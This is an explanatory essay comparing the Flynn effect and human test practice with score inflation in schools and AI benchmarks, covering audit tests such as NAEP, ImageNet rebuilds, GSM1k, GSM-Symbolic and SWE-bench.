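In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn published *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations*, which compared people of similar ages who had taken the same tests a generation apart. Some of the best data came from the Dutch army, which tested nearly all young men with 40 puzzles from Raven's matrices. Between 1952 and 1982 the average score rose by about 20 IQ points. Since about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, a conscript who was average in 1982 would have ranked near the top tenth in 1952.

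The large gains on matrix tests were a surprise because these tests were supposed to leave culture out. Scores rose most on shape puzzles and least on vocabulary, the opposite of what we would expect if schooling and daily life were changing what people knew. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) puts the worldwide gain at roughly two to four points per decade since the early twentieth century, with gains about twice as large for fluid as for crystallized intelligence. Cattell's own non-verbal test also showed large gains.

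Genes cannot have changed enough in 30 years to explain the rise in scores. *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on "Culture-Free" Tests* (Fox and Mitchum, 2013) cites a study of 69,000 pairs of Norwegian brothers in which the rise appeared within families. Luck also cannot explain a higher average over thousands of conscripts, so ability, prior exposure, or both must have risen.

Flynn doubted that the Dutch gains in IQ scores reflected higher ability. Gains of that size should have given the Netherlands many times more exceptionally intelligent people than a generation earlier, but he found no sign of a matching rise in achievement. *Rising Scores on IQ tests* left open whether the gains were real or reflected "some specialized knack for taking tests". For a long time nobody could explain precisely what that knack might be.

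### Matching things that do not look alike

Fox and Mitchum propose that later generations make analogies differently, and they describe the difference in enough detail to predict which puzzles should have become easier.

Their account starts with the parts of a puzzle that a solver notices, which they call objects, and the role each object plays in the pattern. In "sun is to planet as nucleus is to…", anyone who knows what a sun is already knows its role, which is that planets go round it. The shapes in a matrix have no roles that a solver knows in advance. In an invented example, the top row has two crosses, then an empty cell. The middle row has a wave, an empty cell and another wave. The bottom row has an empty cell, a hook and the cell to fill in.

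The answer is a hook, because any object that appears in a row appears there twice. Fox and Mitchum point out that this rule, which also solves the hardest items in Raven's test, is no stranger than the one people use to sort socks. But nothing about a cross suggests that it is half of a pair. The solver has to see that the crosses in one row correspond to the waves in the next, even though they look different and are in different positions. To see this, the solver has to set aside the first description of the puzzle ("cross, cross, nothing") and work out each object's role.

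Fox and Mitchum grade rules by how little the matching objects have in common.

| Level | What matching objects share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appearance and position | In the matrix of shapes and dots, one dot always appears on the left, two in the middle and three on the right |
| 2 | Appearance or position | In the same matrix, each full row has a circle, but in a different column |
| 3 | Only their role in the pattern | The crosses and the waves |

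Among people born since about 1970, matrices are harder when the objects to be matched look dissimilar. In one experiment that Fox and Mitchum cite, researchers replaced the shapes in Raven's puzzles with letters or letter-like symbols but kept the relations the same. The originals were hardest and the versions with ordinary letters easiest, presumably because two copies of the letter A are obviously the same thing. Patricia Carpenter's computer simulations of solvers are consistent with this. Her weaker program matched objects only if people usually gave them the same name. Her stronger one had extra procedures for trying other matches when that failed, and people can learn such procedures.

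If later generations learned it, their advantage should be greatest on puzzles with dissimilar objects, and not especially large on puzzles that merely combine many rules, which are hard for a different reason. To test this, Fox and Mitchum found published results for each of the 36 puzzles in Raven's advanced test. One set came from 2,256 young British people, mostly air force recruits, who were born around 1940 and took the test in about 1961. The other came from 1,611 students in four countries, born about 50 years later.

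The two groups had nearly the same average, 60% correct against 63%, so this comparison does not show the general rise in scores. But the later group did better mainly on puzzles with dissimilar objects. After allowing for the number of rules, the correlation between dissimilarity and the gain on a puzzle was 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation between the number of rules and the gain was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few puzzles.

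The groups also differed in country, sex and occupation, any of which could affect which puzzles people found easy. But each of the five modern samples showed the same pattern when compared separately with the recruits. Fox and Mitchum also had to assume that both generations saw the same objects in each puzzle, and a problem with this assumption is harder to rule out. If young people in 1961 divided the figures up differently, part of the change happened at an earlier step than the one the theory describes.

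A second study, by Fox and Mitchum, looked at wrong answers, which can show how far a solver got. Someone who applies two of a puzzle's three rules will often choose an option that is right in two respects. The study compared 72 people with an average age of 73 and 151 with an average age of 19. If older people lose points on dissimilar objects, an older person should have worked out more rules than a younger person with the same total. The study found this, so equal scores did not mean the same thing in the two groups.

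Fox and Mitchum did not find that younger people coped with more dissimilar objects than older people with the same total score, which would have been more direct evidence. They attribute this to the answer options, few of which would reveal such a difference. That is plausible, but it leaves the theory's central claim dependent on the comparison of old results. The second study also cannot separate the effect of being born in 1940 from the effect of being 73.

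Fox and Mitchum's next study, *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* (2014), dealt with age. It used two tests in which people continue a series of letters or of months and days. An easy kind of series runs *a y b y c y d y*, and the next letter is *e*. The repeated *y* marks where each step begins, and the other letters follow the alphabet. A harder one runs *a b b a c d d c e f f*, and the next letter is again *e*. The solver has to notice the groups of four and see that *a*, *c* and *e* have the same role, opening and closing a group.

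The study compared 511 people born between 1899 and 1920 with 723 born between 1921 and 1940, all tested between the ages of 58 and 79. The later group scored the equivalent of about 6 IQ points higher overall. Among people of equal overall ability on these tests, those born later again did better on the items that required more abstract matching, as the theory predicted. A third group, born between 1941 and 1971, continued the trend, though its members were much younger when tested.

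This is a good test of the theory because it checked a specific prediction about a different kind of puzzle and removed the difference in age. However, the researchers were testing their own theory with their own classification of the items, and they assumed that both generations knew the alphabet equally well. If they are right, people learned more than how to do matrices. They became readier to look past appearances for a shared role, which also helps with strings of letters.

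### Did ability rise as well?

A change in how people solve certain puzzles does not rule out a general improvement in reasoning. Comparing the gains on different subtests is one way to look for such an improvement. In an invented example, each extra unit of ability raises scores by 2 points on one subtest and 3 on another. If a generation gains one unit of ability but its scores rise by 2 points on the first subtest and 8 on the second, the extra ability cannot explain 5 of those 8 points. In the formula for an item's dependence on a construct, the second subtest's α has risen, meaning that the subtest has become easier at the same level of ability.

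Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, applied this reasoning to five sets of results, including Dutch adults' scores from 1967 and 1999 and Dutch children's from 1982 and 1993. In each set, they fitted one model to both generations and tested whether the same parameter values fit both. They did not, so measurement invariance between generations was "untenable", though the bias affected only some of the subtests. IQ scores from 1967 and 1999 therefore do not measure quite the same thing. Ability may still have changed between generations, but the rise in total scores is a poor measure of how much.

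Andrzejewski and colleagues found something different in Austria. They compared 1,392 people who took the same test in 2005, 2011 or 2018, and scores rose on all six subtests. The largest gain, on continuing a series of numbers, was about 0.9 standard deviations, or about 14 points on an IQ scale. The subtests also seemed to correlate slightly less with one another. A single common factor accounted for 90.8% of the differences between people in 2005 and 89.2% in 2018, though this decline was too small to distinguish from chance. It would fit a population whose members increasingly specialise, so that someone good with numbers is a little less likely to be good with words too.

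Invariance held in the Austrian data, which suggests that abilities really rose. But the researchers could check invariance only for 2011 and 2018, because they had no answers to individual items from 2005, and seven years is a short time for people's familiarity with a test to change. The check is still worth making over short periods. Andrzejewski and colleagues cite an apparent fall in French adult IQ between 1999 and 2009 that disappeared when other researchers found that some items worked differently for the later group.

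A newer American study makes the pattern of gains less certain. In *To g or Not to g?*, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026) used the scores of 1,187 twins from Louisville, Kentucky, who took one or more of three editions of the Wechsler children's test between 1957 and 1999. They could measure the Flynn effect both by comparing children born earlier and later and by seeing how far scores dropped when a new edition compared children with a more recent reference group.

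Both methods showed a rise in scores. Children gained more on the performance subtests, such as copying patterns with blocks, than on the verbal ones when gains were measured by the change of edition, but slightly more on the verbal subtests when they were measured by date of birth. Gains on individual subtests followed no clear order and were not proportional to how strongly each subtest depended on the common factor *g*.

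The idea that gains are always greatest on abstract material is therefore less certain than it seemed in 1987. The study is only weak evidence against Fox and Mitchum, because its Wechsler subtests did not include matrices, but it is evidence against treating the Flynn effect as a single change, whether in ability or in familiarity. Giangrande and colleagues add that correlations between subtests depend on several features of the statistical model, so weaker correlations, like those in the Austrian data, cannot show by themselves whether average *g* has risen or fallen.

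Better nutrition is one of the main rival explanations for the rise in scores. Food supplements can raise test scores, but Fox and Mitchum note that the effects are small and that scores did not generally rise when and where diets improved. They find more support for their own view in how the gains were distributed. For much of the century, the number of very low scores fell more than the number of very high scores rose. But better food would also help the worst-off most, so this pattern fits both explanations.

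The case for schooling is stronger. In a 2018 meta-analysis covering more than 600,000 people, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each additional year of education adds between 1 and 5 IQ points. Schooling also fits Fox and Mitchum's account, because school is one place where children learn to ask what two unlike things have in common. Flynn and a colleague gave the example of a child who is asked how dusk and dawn are alike. The child considers the half-lit sky, rejects it, and then realizes that both separate day from night. This child has learned what examiners want, but also a way of thinking about categories that is useful in other subjects.

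Recent figures also leave the cause of the gains uncertain. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) compared the scores of 186 people on the old and new editions of the main adult test and found that the American gain had slowed to about 1.2 points per decade, from a long-standing rate of about 3. It also cites a study of more than 10,000 American adolescents in which matrices scores rose among the most able and fell among the least able, the opposite of the older pattern. A slowdown would be expected once almost everyone knows how such puzzles work, but gains from food and schooling would level off as well.

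Later generations probably did become better at some kinds of reasoning, but their scores on supposedly culture-free tests exaggerate the improvement because those scores also depend on a learned approach. Nobody can say how much each contributed to the rise in scores, because the generations differ in almost every way.

### Taking the same kind of test twice

Experiments on individuals can isolate the effect of practice, because someone who retakes a test a month later has had no better food or schooling in between. In 2007 John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies covering 134,436 people who had retaken a cognitive ability test. The average gain was 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. The gain was larger when the questions were identical, which suggests that people remembered some of them, but people also gained when the questions were new. The gain on new questions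 matters here because keeping questions secret cannot prevent it.

Jana Scharfen and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2018, covering 153,185 people. Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation at the second sitting and about half a standard deviation by the third, after which further sittings added little. A newcomer can therefore score about 7 IQ points lower than an equally able person who has taken the test twice before. The plateau helps examiners, because a few practice sittings should bring most people close to the point where more practice stops helping.

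A 2007 analysis by Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues suggests that people mostly do not reason better after these sittings. Across 64 studies, people improved least on the subtests that depended most on *g*. After statistical corrections the correlation was −1.00, which is too perfect to take literally, but the direction is clear enough. Practice helped most where the score depended on skills particular to the task.

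Benedikt Schneider, Jörn Sparfeldt and colleagues taught students the rules directly, using a short video that explained the ones common in matrix puzzles, and the students' scores rose. The students had to apply the rules to puzzles they had not seen, so the gain came from knowing the type of task, not from remembering answers.

Such teaching can also change what the test measures. Patrick Loesche, Jennifer Wiley and Marcus Hasselhorn gave some people the rules of Raven's advanced test before they started. Those people's scores depended on working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind, at least as much as other people's scores did, and significantly more in two of the experiments. This is probably because someone who already knows the rules doesn't have to discover them and only has to keep track of which rule applies to which part of the figure.

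### Millions of look-alike puzzles

A developer can give a model a million practice runs at a type of intelligence test, far more than any person gets, without ever seeing the test itself. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a method in which the developer asks a model to write more tasks like a benchmark's public examples. Given the earlier example of coloured blocks that fall onto a grey line, the model might write tasks in which blocks fall sideways, stick together when they touch, or stop above a gap.

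A model then tries to solve the new tasks, and a program checks its answers. Checking is easy for ARC-AGI because each output grid is either exactly right or wrong. The developer keeps the chains of reasoning that led to correct grids, trains the model on them, and repeats the process with the improved model. After millions of tasks, the model has worked on tasks similar to almost any that the benchmark's designers might have thought of. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this a dense sampling of the task space.

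Keeping tasks secret and searching for copied items do not stop a model from benefiting from practice on similar tasks. A benchmark's hidden tasks are normally much like its public ones, because the same people wrote both to the same guidelines. A model that has practised on enough tasks similar to the public ones has therefore also practised on tasks similar to the hidden ones. It may then need little or none of the on-the-spot rule-finding that the test is supposed to require.

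Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winning team in that year's open competition made heavy use of machine-written tasks. Its small model scored 24% on the hidden tasks of the benchmark's second version, ahead of 1,454 other teams. The team also continued training the model on each test puzzle's own examples, so the score does not show how much the machine-written tasks contributed.

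Chollet and colleagues believe that the large companies' models have been through something similar, on purpose or by accident, for both the first and second versions of the benchmark. Their published evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC-AGI's colours for the digits 3 and 6 without being prompted to. A model picking two different colours at random from a list of ten would get both right once in 90 tries on average, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

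It shows that the model had learned something about ARC-AGI, but not that anyone trained it on millions of look-alike tasks. The colour code is public and appears in programs, articles and discussions about the benchmark, which a developer could collect without thinking of the test. The evidence also comes from a single model's reasoning, and knowing that 3 means green does not by itself help much in working out where a green block should go. Chollet and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether the exposure was deliberate or measure how much it raised scores.

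Testers could shuffle the digits, so that 3 stood for a different colour in every task, and see whether scores fell. A large fall would show that the model relied on the familiar code. If scores stayed the same, familiarity could still be raising them, because skill gained from practice on ARC-like puzzles could survive the change.

There is also evidence that exposure does not account for all high scores. CompressARC, a prizewinning system in the same competition, started with random numbers instead of learned ones and trained only on the puzzle it was solving. It still solved 20% of the evaluation tasks in the first version. Chollet and colleagues themselves say that reasoning models have made real progress and can now handle tasks some distance from what they have learned. They claim that exposure adds to this by an unknown amount, which is similar to the situation with the Flynn effect.

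They therefore advise making the hidden tasks different in kind from the public ones. Machine learning developers usually do the opposite and want the test to resemble the training examples. The change also means that test takers can no longer use the public tasks to find out what the hidden ones will demand, but that drawback is acceptable in a test of how well a system deals with the unfamiliar.

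### Giving every model the same practice

A test maker who cannot prevent practice may be able to equalise it. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt proposed a way to do this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, such as adding exam-style questions to the data. They distinguish this from training on the test items and do not regard it as misconduct.

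They compared more than 50 openly available language models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on the exam questions of MMLU and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Larger models trained on more text usually score higher, so the comparison had to allow for the amount of computing used in training. In essence they fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + b · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + error

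Here r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of computing, c is the point where models start to beat guessing, and b is how fast they improve after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ (theta) is the advantage of a newer model over an older one that used the same amount of computing. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K.

To test whether this meant that developers had learned to build better models, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same additional training on material suited to the task (multiple-choice questions for MMLU and worked mathematics problems for GSM8K) and then retested them. The older models caught up, and θ fell to about zero. The newer models' advantage had apparently come from training of this kind that the older ones had lacked.

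Some of this practice can be superficial. In another experiment, newer and older models did about equally well on two other sets of questions under the usual scoring, which is based on the probability a model assigns to the full text of each answer. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with options labelled A to D, the newer models did better. The subject matter had not changed, so their advantage lay in handling lettered options. The older models were at the same disadvantage as a child who knows the answer but has never filled in a multiple-choice sheet.

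The correction also alters the well-known claim that some abilities emerge suddenly once a model passes a certain size. On MMLU, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then scores start to improve. After the extra training, scores began to improve at a much smaller size. Evidently, the earlier scores had understated what some small models knew because the models were unfamiliar with the format.

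This is the nearest AI counterpart to letting everyone sit a test three times before the score counts, and testers can control exactly how much of this practice each model gets, which they can't do with people. However, testers need to be able to train the model, and the largest companies seldom let outsiders do so fully. The extra training must also be enough to bring a model with no previous practice level with one that has had a great deal, and a few thousand examples may not offset millions. The models in the study were small or middle-sized by current standards and date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures of 7 and 17 points are weak evidence about today's systems.

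There is also an objection in principle, which is that the score after the extra training measures how well a model performs once someone has prepared it for the task. That is useful to a company that intends to prepare the model anyway. But a person who just wants to ask the model a question cares how it performs without that preparation, and for that person the newer model really was better.

### Whether learning a format is cheating

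Few people would call it cheating to have grown up in 1990 instead of 1940, or to have taken an aptitude test before. Preparing pupils or a model for one particular test and presenting the result as general ability is closer to cheating. But the resulting puzzle-solving may be exactly the same in both cases, so how people acquired a skill doesn't determine whether their scores are misleading.

How widely a skill applies helps show whether a higher score reflects better reasoning. Fox and Mitchum's later-born groups had an advantage on matrices and another on letters and months, so whatever they had learned worked on more than one kind of test. It seems reasonable to count this as an improvement in reasoning, even if it came from culture. Most of the gain from repeating a test seems limited to that type of test, and the newer models' gain on lettered options had little to do with the subjects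 of the questions. Both gains involve learning, but a score that includes them exaggerates any ability broader than the format.

How widely a skill must apply also depends on the claim someone wants to make. A firm choosing software to solve millions of ARC-like puzzles would have no reason to object if the software had trained on millions of others. That training becomes a problem when someone cites the same score as evidence that the system can find rules it has never met. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so under his definition the amount of practice is part of the result. If a child starts to look for pairs after a dozen matrices and a model does so only after a million, the child has learned the skill more efficiently, even if both give the same answer.

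## Preparing for a known test, and checking the gains with a second one

How much people practise for a test depends on what a good score is worth to them. Someone who solves matrices for a psychologist gains little from a few extra points. A school that could lose money or staff over its results has good reason to study the test as well as the subject, and so does an AI company whose customers compare models by their scores.

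In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana that paid private contractors according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. Campbell still thought that achievement tests could be good indicators where teachers aimed at general competence.

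A test can therefore be trustworthy before anyone attaches a reward to it and misleading afterwards. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, Ho and Polikoff (2025) accept that evidence of a test's validity gathered when little depended on the results is not enough to justify using the test to judge schools. They want test makers to plan for such uses from the start, rather than leave the problem to whoever adds the rewards later.

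### Four ways to raise a score

Score inflation occurs when scores rise more than the ability they are meant to measure. Whether preparation causes it depends on how people prepare. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) proposes a classification of test preparation, which this table simplifies.

| Way of preparing | In a school | In AI development | Does it inflate scores? |
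|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching more or better | Longer lessons, better explanations | Broader or better training data | Generally not |
| Shifting effort to tested topics | Less geometry, more algebra | More data on the subjects a benchmark covers | Yes, if the neglected topics matter too |
| Drilling the format | Tricks for multiple-choice items | Practice with a benchmark's answer style | Usually |
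| Cheating | Giving pupils the answers | Deliberately training on the test items | Yes |

Shifting effort between topics, which Koretz calls reallocation, is the hardest of these to judge, because the pupils really do learn what the test covers. In an invented example, a mathematics course consists of algebra and geometry, which matter equally, but algebra carries 80% of the marks in the test. A school moves lessons from geometry to algebra. Its pupils' mastery of algebra rises by 10 points out of 100, and their mastery of geometry falls by 5. Their test score changes by

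0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

but their mastery of mathematics as a whole changes by only

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5

Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, call the 0.8 a test weight, meaning how much the score changes when performance on that topic changes by one point. They call the 0.5 an inference weight, meaning how much the topic matters to the conclusion people want to draw. The algebra and geometry results are both accurate, but the total score is inflated because it combines them with the wrong weights.

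Coaching, or drilling pupils on a test's format, can inflate scores even on a single topic. *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) gives an example from New York, where pupils had to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. Four of the five items on this skill over four years showed four numbers with the same base, 10, and asked for the largest. A teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the biggest small raised digit and, if two tied, the one with the bigger number in front. Pupils who followed this advice would answer those items correctly without knowing what an exponent is.

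Coaching of this kind works only if next year's test resembles last year's, as it often does. In New York's eighth-grade mathematics tests, one algebra standard came up six times in four years while another never appeared. Koretz explains that reusing old items as templates is cheap, that parents and teachers protest when a test surprises them, and that similar items make it easier to compare one year with the next. Ease of comparison was a sound reason when nobody was trying to exploit the similarity. When schools are under pressure to raise scores, a test built from similar items precisely measures performance on familiar items rather than knowledge of the subject.

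### Checking a gain with an audit test

An audit test is a second, unfamiliar test of the same ability, given to see whether gains on the first carry over. If pupils have become better at mathematics, they should also do better on a mathematics test for which nobody has prepared them. The simplest estimate is

inflation = gain on the rewarded test − gain on the audit test

In the example above, an audit test that weighted algebra and geometry equally would show a gain of 2.5 points, so the estimated inflation would be 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 points. Real tests rarely share a scale, so researchers often divide each gain by the spread of scores on that test before subtracting.

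*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) reports what Koretz later called the first empirical study of score inflation, conducted in a large, poor urban school district that was left unnamed. The district had used a commercial multiple-choice test, called Test C in the study, until 1986, and then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. They reported scores in school years and months, so a third-grader who scored 3.7 was average for the time of year.

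| Mathematics test | Year | Score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, as the district's own test | 1986 | 4.25 |
| Test B, newly introduced | 1987 | 3.7 |
| Test B, after three more years | 1990 | 4.3 |
| Test C, given again by the researchers | 1990 | 3.83 |

Scores fell when the district changed its test and then recovered on the new one. But scores on Test C, which the schools no longer prepared for, were about four months lower than in 1986. The children did not necessarily know less mathematics than in 1986, because that year's scores were probably inflated too, by preparation for Test C. After adjusting Test C to more recent norms, the researchers found a gap of about six months between the two tests in 1990.

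Pupils might have done badly on the researchers' tests because nothing depended on them. To check, the researchers gave some pupils another version of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the district's testing. Their scores were within one month or two percentile points of the official ones, so lack of effort probably explains little of the gap. The close match also suggests that teachers had not drilled the exact questions, although practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small effect.

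The researchers then wrote a test with the same content as Test B but different formats, including open-ended questions. Because such questions are harder, the researchers used pupils in two other districts to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. After this correction, pupils in the original district still scored 15 percentile points lower in mathematics and 7 points lower in reading on the new test than on Test B.

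The findings in reading were less consistent. Pupils who took both commercial tests scored about seven months lower on Test C in mathematics but no lower in reading. A change in the pupil population cannot explain the general decline, because the average share of minority pupils in the schools hardly changed.

*Source of Lake Wobegon* objects that the evidence for score inflation is "less than abundant" and that both the district and the tests in this study are unidentified. The complaint is fair, since the study covers a single district and grade and nobody else can check the tests. The district and tests were kept secret for a reason, though: another district had withdrawn weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences of being recognised. The study compared tests distributed at random among schools, but it had no comparable schools without pressure, so it is better evidence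 that gains failed to carry over than that pressure was the cause.

### Kentucky, and audit items inside the test

In a larger case, Kentucky began rewarding and punishing schools in the early 1990s according to their results on a new test. The state legislature required the test to follow the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test given to samples of pupils. NAEP was an unusually suitable audit test because it shared this framework and schools rarely prepare for it.

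After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP, so the estimated inflation was the whole gain. Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron then examined mathematics in a 1998 study published by RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* project. According to Koretz, gains after three years were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP in both fourth and eighth grade, which would mean that about three-quarters of the state-test gain was inflation.

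Kentucky's test consisted mainly of written answers and practical tasks, so replacing multiple-choice questions evidently does not prevent the problem. The teachers' accounts fit the scores. *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reports that teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills.

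Few places have an audit test as suitable as NAEP was for Kentucky, and NAEP tests only three grades and is not given every year. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed putting audit items into the rewarded test. Some would cover parts of the subject that the test normally leaves out, such as the neglected geometry. Others would cover the usual material in an unusual style. If the usual items show lines that slope upwards, an audit item might show one that slopes downwards.

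The same pupils answer both kinds of item on the same day, with the same consequences, so differences in motivation or attendance no longer matter. Audit items that keep changing would also give teachers less reason to drill a narrow set of questions. In an early trial on mathematics tests in three grades, the gap between ordinary and audit items was related in many comparisons to things that earlier research had linked to test preparation, such as a school's poverty or a pupil having scored just below the pass mark the year before. There was no such relationship in the other comparisons.

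### What a gap cannot prove

A gap between two tests measures inflation only if both require the same abilities in the same proportions. Suppose the audit test in the algebra example gave 80% of its marks to geometry. With the same pupils and the same lessons, the score on it would fall by 2 points, and the estimated inflation would be 9 points, double the true figure.

Differences in difficulty between the two tests can bias the estimate of score inflation in either direction. If most pupils already get the easy items on the rewarded test right, they have little room to improve there and may gain more on a harder audit test, which would make the estimated inflation negative. Motivation and changes in which pupils take each test can also make the gains differ.

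Score trends can also differ between tests when nobody is under much pressure. American fourth-graders' mathematics scores rose considerably faster on the main version of NAEP than on its long-term version, and far faster than on an international test. CRESST (2003), a research centre for educational testing, concluded that comparing trends is useful only when the difference is very large. The difference in the Kentucky reading result is easily large enough. For smaller differences, CRESST recommends finding out which skills improved and whether teachers had concentrated on them.

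### Rebuilt tests for image recognition

AI audits usually compare scores on two tests at one time, because researchers seldom have a model's earlier scores from before its developer began preparing. The gap then includes any difference in difficulty between the tests:

gap for one model = difference in difficulty + effect of that model's exposure + error

Testing several models helps separate the effect of a harder test from the effect of exposure. A harder test should lower all their scores, while exposure should matter most for the models that had the most of it.

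The best-known early audit of this kind is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt image benchmarks. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that image-recognition systems must sort into 1,000 categories. For years, researchers had chosen between systems by their scores on the same test photographs, and many suspected that the winners were tuned to those photographs. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new ones, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The ranking of the systems held, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.

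The newest and highest-scoring systems lost slightly less than the others, though they should have lost the most if years of tuning had caused the drop. Each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, so the improvements carried over.

The choice of photographs made a large difference to the scores. Recht and colleagues had asked people whether each photograph showed the object in its label. When they built another version of the test from the photographs whose labels people confirmed most often, the systems scored slightly higher than on the original. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found that the main new test was harder than intended. Recht's team had matched old and new photographs on how many people recognised the object, but only a few people judged each photograph, so some unclear ones got high marks by chance. After correcting for this, Engstrom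 and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

This is strong evidence that harder photographs, not memorisation, caused most of the drop. It does not rule out tuning that helped every system equally, which would leave the ranking unchanged. It is also weak evidence about competing language models, because they do not learn from the same data.

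### New versions of old mathematics problems

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI published GSM1k in 2024 as an audit test for GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems. People wrote about 1,200 new problems without help from language models. The researchers matched the two sets on the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved the problems, so a difference in difficulty is a less likely explanation for any gap in scores than in the ImageNet study.

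Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models at the time lost little or nothing. The models that assigned the highest probability to the exact wording of GSM8K tended to lose more, which suggests exposure to the test because a difference in difficulty alone would not produce this pattern. The relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. Even the models with the largest losses could still solve many new problems, so they had learned some mathematics in addition to parts of the test.

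GSM-Symbolic, released the same year by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, altered existing problems instead of commissioning new ones. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each with 50 combinations of names and numbers. Nwadike and colleagues explain that using many controlled variants reduces what a model gains from having memorised a fixed set. Most of the 25 models tested scored lower on the variants than on the originals, and scores varied from one set of 100 variants to another. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

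Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that scores on sets of 100 questions should vary by chance. For a model with a 95% chance of solving each problem, the expected spread is

√(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. GPT-4o, which averaged 94.9% on the variants, had a spread of about 1.9 points, no more than luck would produce. Its average was also almost the same as on the original problems. Larger drops by weaker models need another explanation, but it could be that some of the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

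In another experiment from the same study, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each problem, for instance that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five. GPT-4o's score fell to 63%, and that of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, fell to 77%. These results are harder to dismiss and show a real weakness, but exposure did not necessarily cause it. Details in school problems usually matter, and some people might subtract the kiwis too, but the study had no human group to show how many.

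The models in these results are now two years old. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), by Shanchao Liang and colleagues, audited newer ones on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real software. The models had to name the file that needed repair, using only a description of the fault. The best model named the right file in 76% of cases from the benchmark but in at most 53% of cases from other projects. Some of this gap may arise because the benchmark's projects are better known or have more predictable file names. But knowing a popular project well is also a form of prior exposure, and it would help less with a company's private code.

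In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that it had helped to create. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Broken tasks are especially harmful in an audit test. If correct repairs fail on 30% of the new benchmark's tasks and on none of the old one's, a model with no prior exposure to the tasks will seem to have an inflated score on the old benchmark.

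### The dispute over letter strings

An audit can also add a demand that is not part of the ability under test. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on several kinds of analogy, including one that used strings of letters. For example, if *i j k* changes to *i j l*, then *r s t* should change to *r s u*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

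Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that familiarity with the alphabet was helping the model. In 2024 they gave people and GPT models similar problems in alphabets where 2 to 20 letters had changed places. If *b* and *u* swap places, *b* comes after *t*, so *r s t* becomes *r s b*. They also tried alphabets made of symbols. People coped fairly well, but the models' scores fell sharply as the alphabets became stranger. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the next letter in a new alphabet, and concluded that the models' ability to reason by analogy was less general than people's.

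Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also required the models to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of that time did badly for other reasons. When they let GPT-4 write and run small programs that could do the counting, it performed about as well as people.

The reply shows that GPT-4 could find the rule in many of these problems, but it does not rule out that prior exposure helped the models in the original test, where the ordinary alphabet meant they did not have to count. Testers should allow the programs if they only want to measure the ability to see an analogy. If they want to know how well a model handles unfamiliar material without help, they should exclude the programs and count the failures.

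### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also inflate scores without improving the model, by testing many times and publishing only the best result. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The best score will be about 20 points too high on average, so publishing it alone would mislead readers even if the company reported it accurately.

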